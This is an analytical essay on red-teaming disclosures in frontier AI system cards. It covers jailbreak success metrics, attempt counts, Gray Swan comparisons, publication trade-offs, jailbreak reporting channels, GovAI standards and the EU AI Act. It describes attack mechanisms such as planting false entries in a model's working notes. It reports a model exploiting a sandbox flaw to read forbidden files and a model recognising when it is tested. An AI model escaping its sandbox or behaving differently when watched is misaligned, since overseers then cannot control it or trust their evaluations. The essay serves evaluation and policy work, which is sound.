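OpenAI has become more open about how its models respond to persistent attackers. Early in 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that an outside firm, Promptfoo, had raised its jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% with multi-turn attacks, and that OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures. The Astra card now plots multi-turn results against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts, so a defender success rate of 90% at n = 10 means that an attacker allowed ten attempts has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

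Other results in the card are averages per query. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, about an eighteenfold drop. Without results for each goal, a reader can't convert that 0.21% per query into a success rate for a persistent attacker.

In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which leaves 8.5% that it didn't refuse. OpenAI's Gray Swan figure for Astra is also 8.5%, but for hidden instructions and fifteen attempts. An "8.5% attack success rate" for Astra could therefore describe either result, and is of little use without the type of attack and the number of attempts.

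GPT-Red had far more practice against OpenAI's models than an outsider could get. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained it over many rounds in which it attacked other models while they learned to defend themselves. For the fixed jailbreak set, OpenAI told attackers like GPT-Red to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the older models look worse, so part of the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from how it built the test.

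OpenAI also took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. This checks whether Astra has only learned to recognise the style of the attackers it was trained against. The older models are still at a disadvantage, because the held-out attacker targeted them too.

The jailbreak tests covered the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. Readers therefore can't tell from the jailbreak rates alone how often an attack would get past the whole product. The card's section on the additional safeguards is labelled as a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI removed details that might help attackers, but its leadership used the full version when it approved the launch.

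In the multi-turn test, OpenAI scored replies by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. This criterion is sensible, but the card's robustness section doesn't identify the judge, its error rates, or the hours that people or programs spent on the attacks. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra needed 29 hours to break into a test build of a browser and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Similar figures for attempts to break Astra would be just as useful.

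Anthropic and OpenAI both use Gray Swan, an outside tester, so its results offer the best chance of a direct comparison. With the same number of attempts, its attack success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI says the attacks on Astra came from competitions in the first quarter and April of 2026. If Anthropic's figure is based on the same attacks and comparable safeguards, Opus 5 was clearly better at resisting them. If Gray Swan changed the attacks between the two tests, that could explain part of the gap.

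The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for working attacks. In its 1 September card, Anthropic writes that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The company deserves credit for reporting the incident, but readers need the reasons for the rating and the tester's view to judge whether it is right.

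Lists of testers are hard to interpret on their own. VentureBeat's early 2026 comparison names Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo for Anthropic, but gives only "400+ external testers" for another developer. These entries indicate the testers' expertise or number, but not how long they worked or what access they had.

Readers who combine figures from such reports can draw badly wrong conclusions. In its earlier comparison of Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's models, VentureBeat put 4.7%, 89% and 5% in one row of a table as single-attempt success rates for coding. The 4.7% came from Gray Swan's benchmark, the 89% from other firms' tests of GPT-5 before patching, and the 5% from a test of malicious code on the much older o1. VentureBeat warned further down that such figures don't measure the same thing, but putting them in one row still encourages readers to compare them.

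Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November statement that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and praises the company for saying so plainly. To judge the change, a reader would need the attack success rates before and after it. They would also need the over-refusal rates, since a stricter boundary may block more harmless requests.

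OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves more carefully in tests, its attack success rate will be lower in tests than in real use. Testers can record whether a model says it is being tested, but a model may also notice without saying so.

### How much to publish

The best argument for publishing attacks and prompts is that outsiders find mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues could audit Chu and colleagues' political prompts only because the prompts and sample replies were public.

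Publishing a working jailbreak can help criminals, at least until the developer fixes it. It also spoils the test, because developers can train on the published attacks. But if the tester keeps everything secret, nobody else can detect an unreliable judge or a badly chosen set of prompts.

Attack texts and harmful replies are dangerous to publish. The number of attempts, the judge's error rates, the exclusions and the hours spent are of little use to an attacker, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them. Publishing the results carries some risk, because an attacker can see which model is easiest to break and start there. But customers and regulators need that information too, and an attacker could learn it by trying several models.

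Testers have found several compromises:

- *Private test sets* keep the items out of training data, as in Gray Swan's benchmarks. The tester can publish a checksum of the set on the day of the test and prove later that nobody has changed it. A checksum doesn't show that the prompts are any good.
- *Staged release* means publishing the attack after the developer has repaired the fault. This works well if the repair is quick and other developers' models don't have the same weakness.
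- *Describing the mechanism* without the prompt is often enough for defenders. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red had found a way to plant a false entry in another model's working notes, so that the model treats an invented result as something it has already verified. Other developers can test for this, although an attacker would learn of the idea as well.
- *Controlled access* lets an auditor see what the public can't. OpenAI shared its biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders while keeping them out of the card.

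An auditor can check a random sample of the judge's verdicts instead of reading everything. If she finds no errors in a sample of 60, she can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong in fewer than about 5% of cases. She should sample successes and failures separately, because the judge's error rates on the two can differ. The public then has to trust the auditor, but she has no stake in the score if somebody else chooses and pays her.

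Competitors can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each could keep its test items from the public but could not quietly drop an awkward result about itself. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on a later card, Mowshowitz suggests that every laboratory run all the tests that any of them runs. This would make the cards far easier to compare, but it would also give each developer more chances to train on the others' tests.

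### How findings reach developers

Much red-teaming happens outside the companies, and the people who do it often have no good way to report what they find. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI set out the problem in an August 2026 proposal for AI Frontiers. They describe these routes:

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak, August 2026 |
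|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks; open, unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement for weapons-related jailbreaks |
| Google DeepMind | Outside the scope of its vulnerability programme; users can flag replies in the product |
| SpaceXAI | Outside the scope of its bounty programme; an email address |
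| Meta | Outside the scope of its vulnerability programme |

The companies choose which researchers can join their bounty programmes and grade the findings by a rubric the researchers can't see. Researchers need the company's consent to discuss their findings elsewhere, and Anthropic's agreement requires this even for jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If the same attack works on three companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one of them may not be free to warn the other two.

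Outside these programmes, a report may get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

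They ask developers to make four changes now:

1. Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the rubric for severity, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals.
3. Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, instead of in short campaigns on one subject.
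4. Share jailbreak data and repairs with other developers routinely, and publish how much they share.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, and to notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the developers finance, and release statistics on how long each company takes to fix its models. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has played a similar role for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's existing process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

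The clearinghouse would warn several companies at once, which no single developer's programme can do. It would also hold many working jailbreaks in one place, so a thief who broke in could do a great deal of damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose vetting the people who submit reports, but the organisation would need equally strict controls on its own staff and computers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also work in the field that would benefit, but this doesn't weaken their account of the current rules, because anyone can check most of it against the companies' published terms.

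Developers' practices match only part of the proposal. Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the Fable 5 shutdown and before the proposal appeared. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for chemical and biological jailbreaks, and argue that outside pressure explains the difference in treatment better than the level of risk does. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because repairing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's later rating framework is a step towards a public rubric, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

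### Common standards and legal duties

There is no agreed standard yet for what a report about safeguards must contain. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, two of which concern comparisons between companies. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily an attacker can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards.

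GovAI also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of deploying a model. A company may sell the same model to the public with strict filters and to approved laboratories with looser ones, and a single figure can't describe both. GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they reassess those safeguards after a new finding. The last two recommendations are to give vetted scientists access to more capable versions and to add oversight wherever the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

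GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would cover all the layers, but strong layers can mask a weak one in a composite unless the developer also publishes the results for each layer.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code agree to build safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report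 describes the evaluations and their results, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs and any available reports from independent evaluators.

The random samples let officials judge some of the replies for themselves. The public gets less information because, under the code, companies are expected to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.
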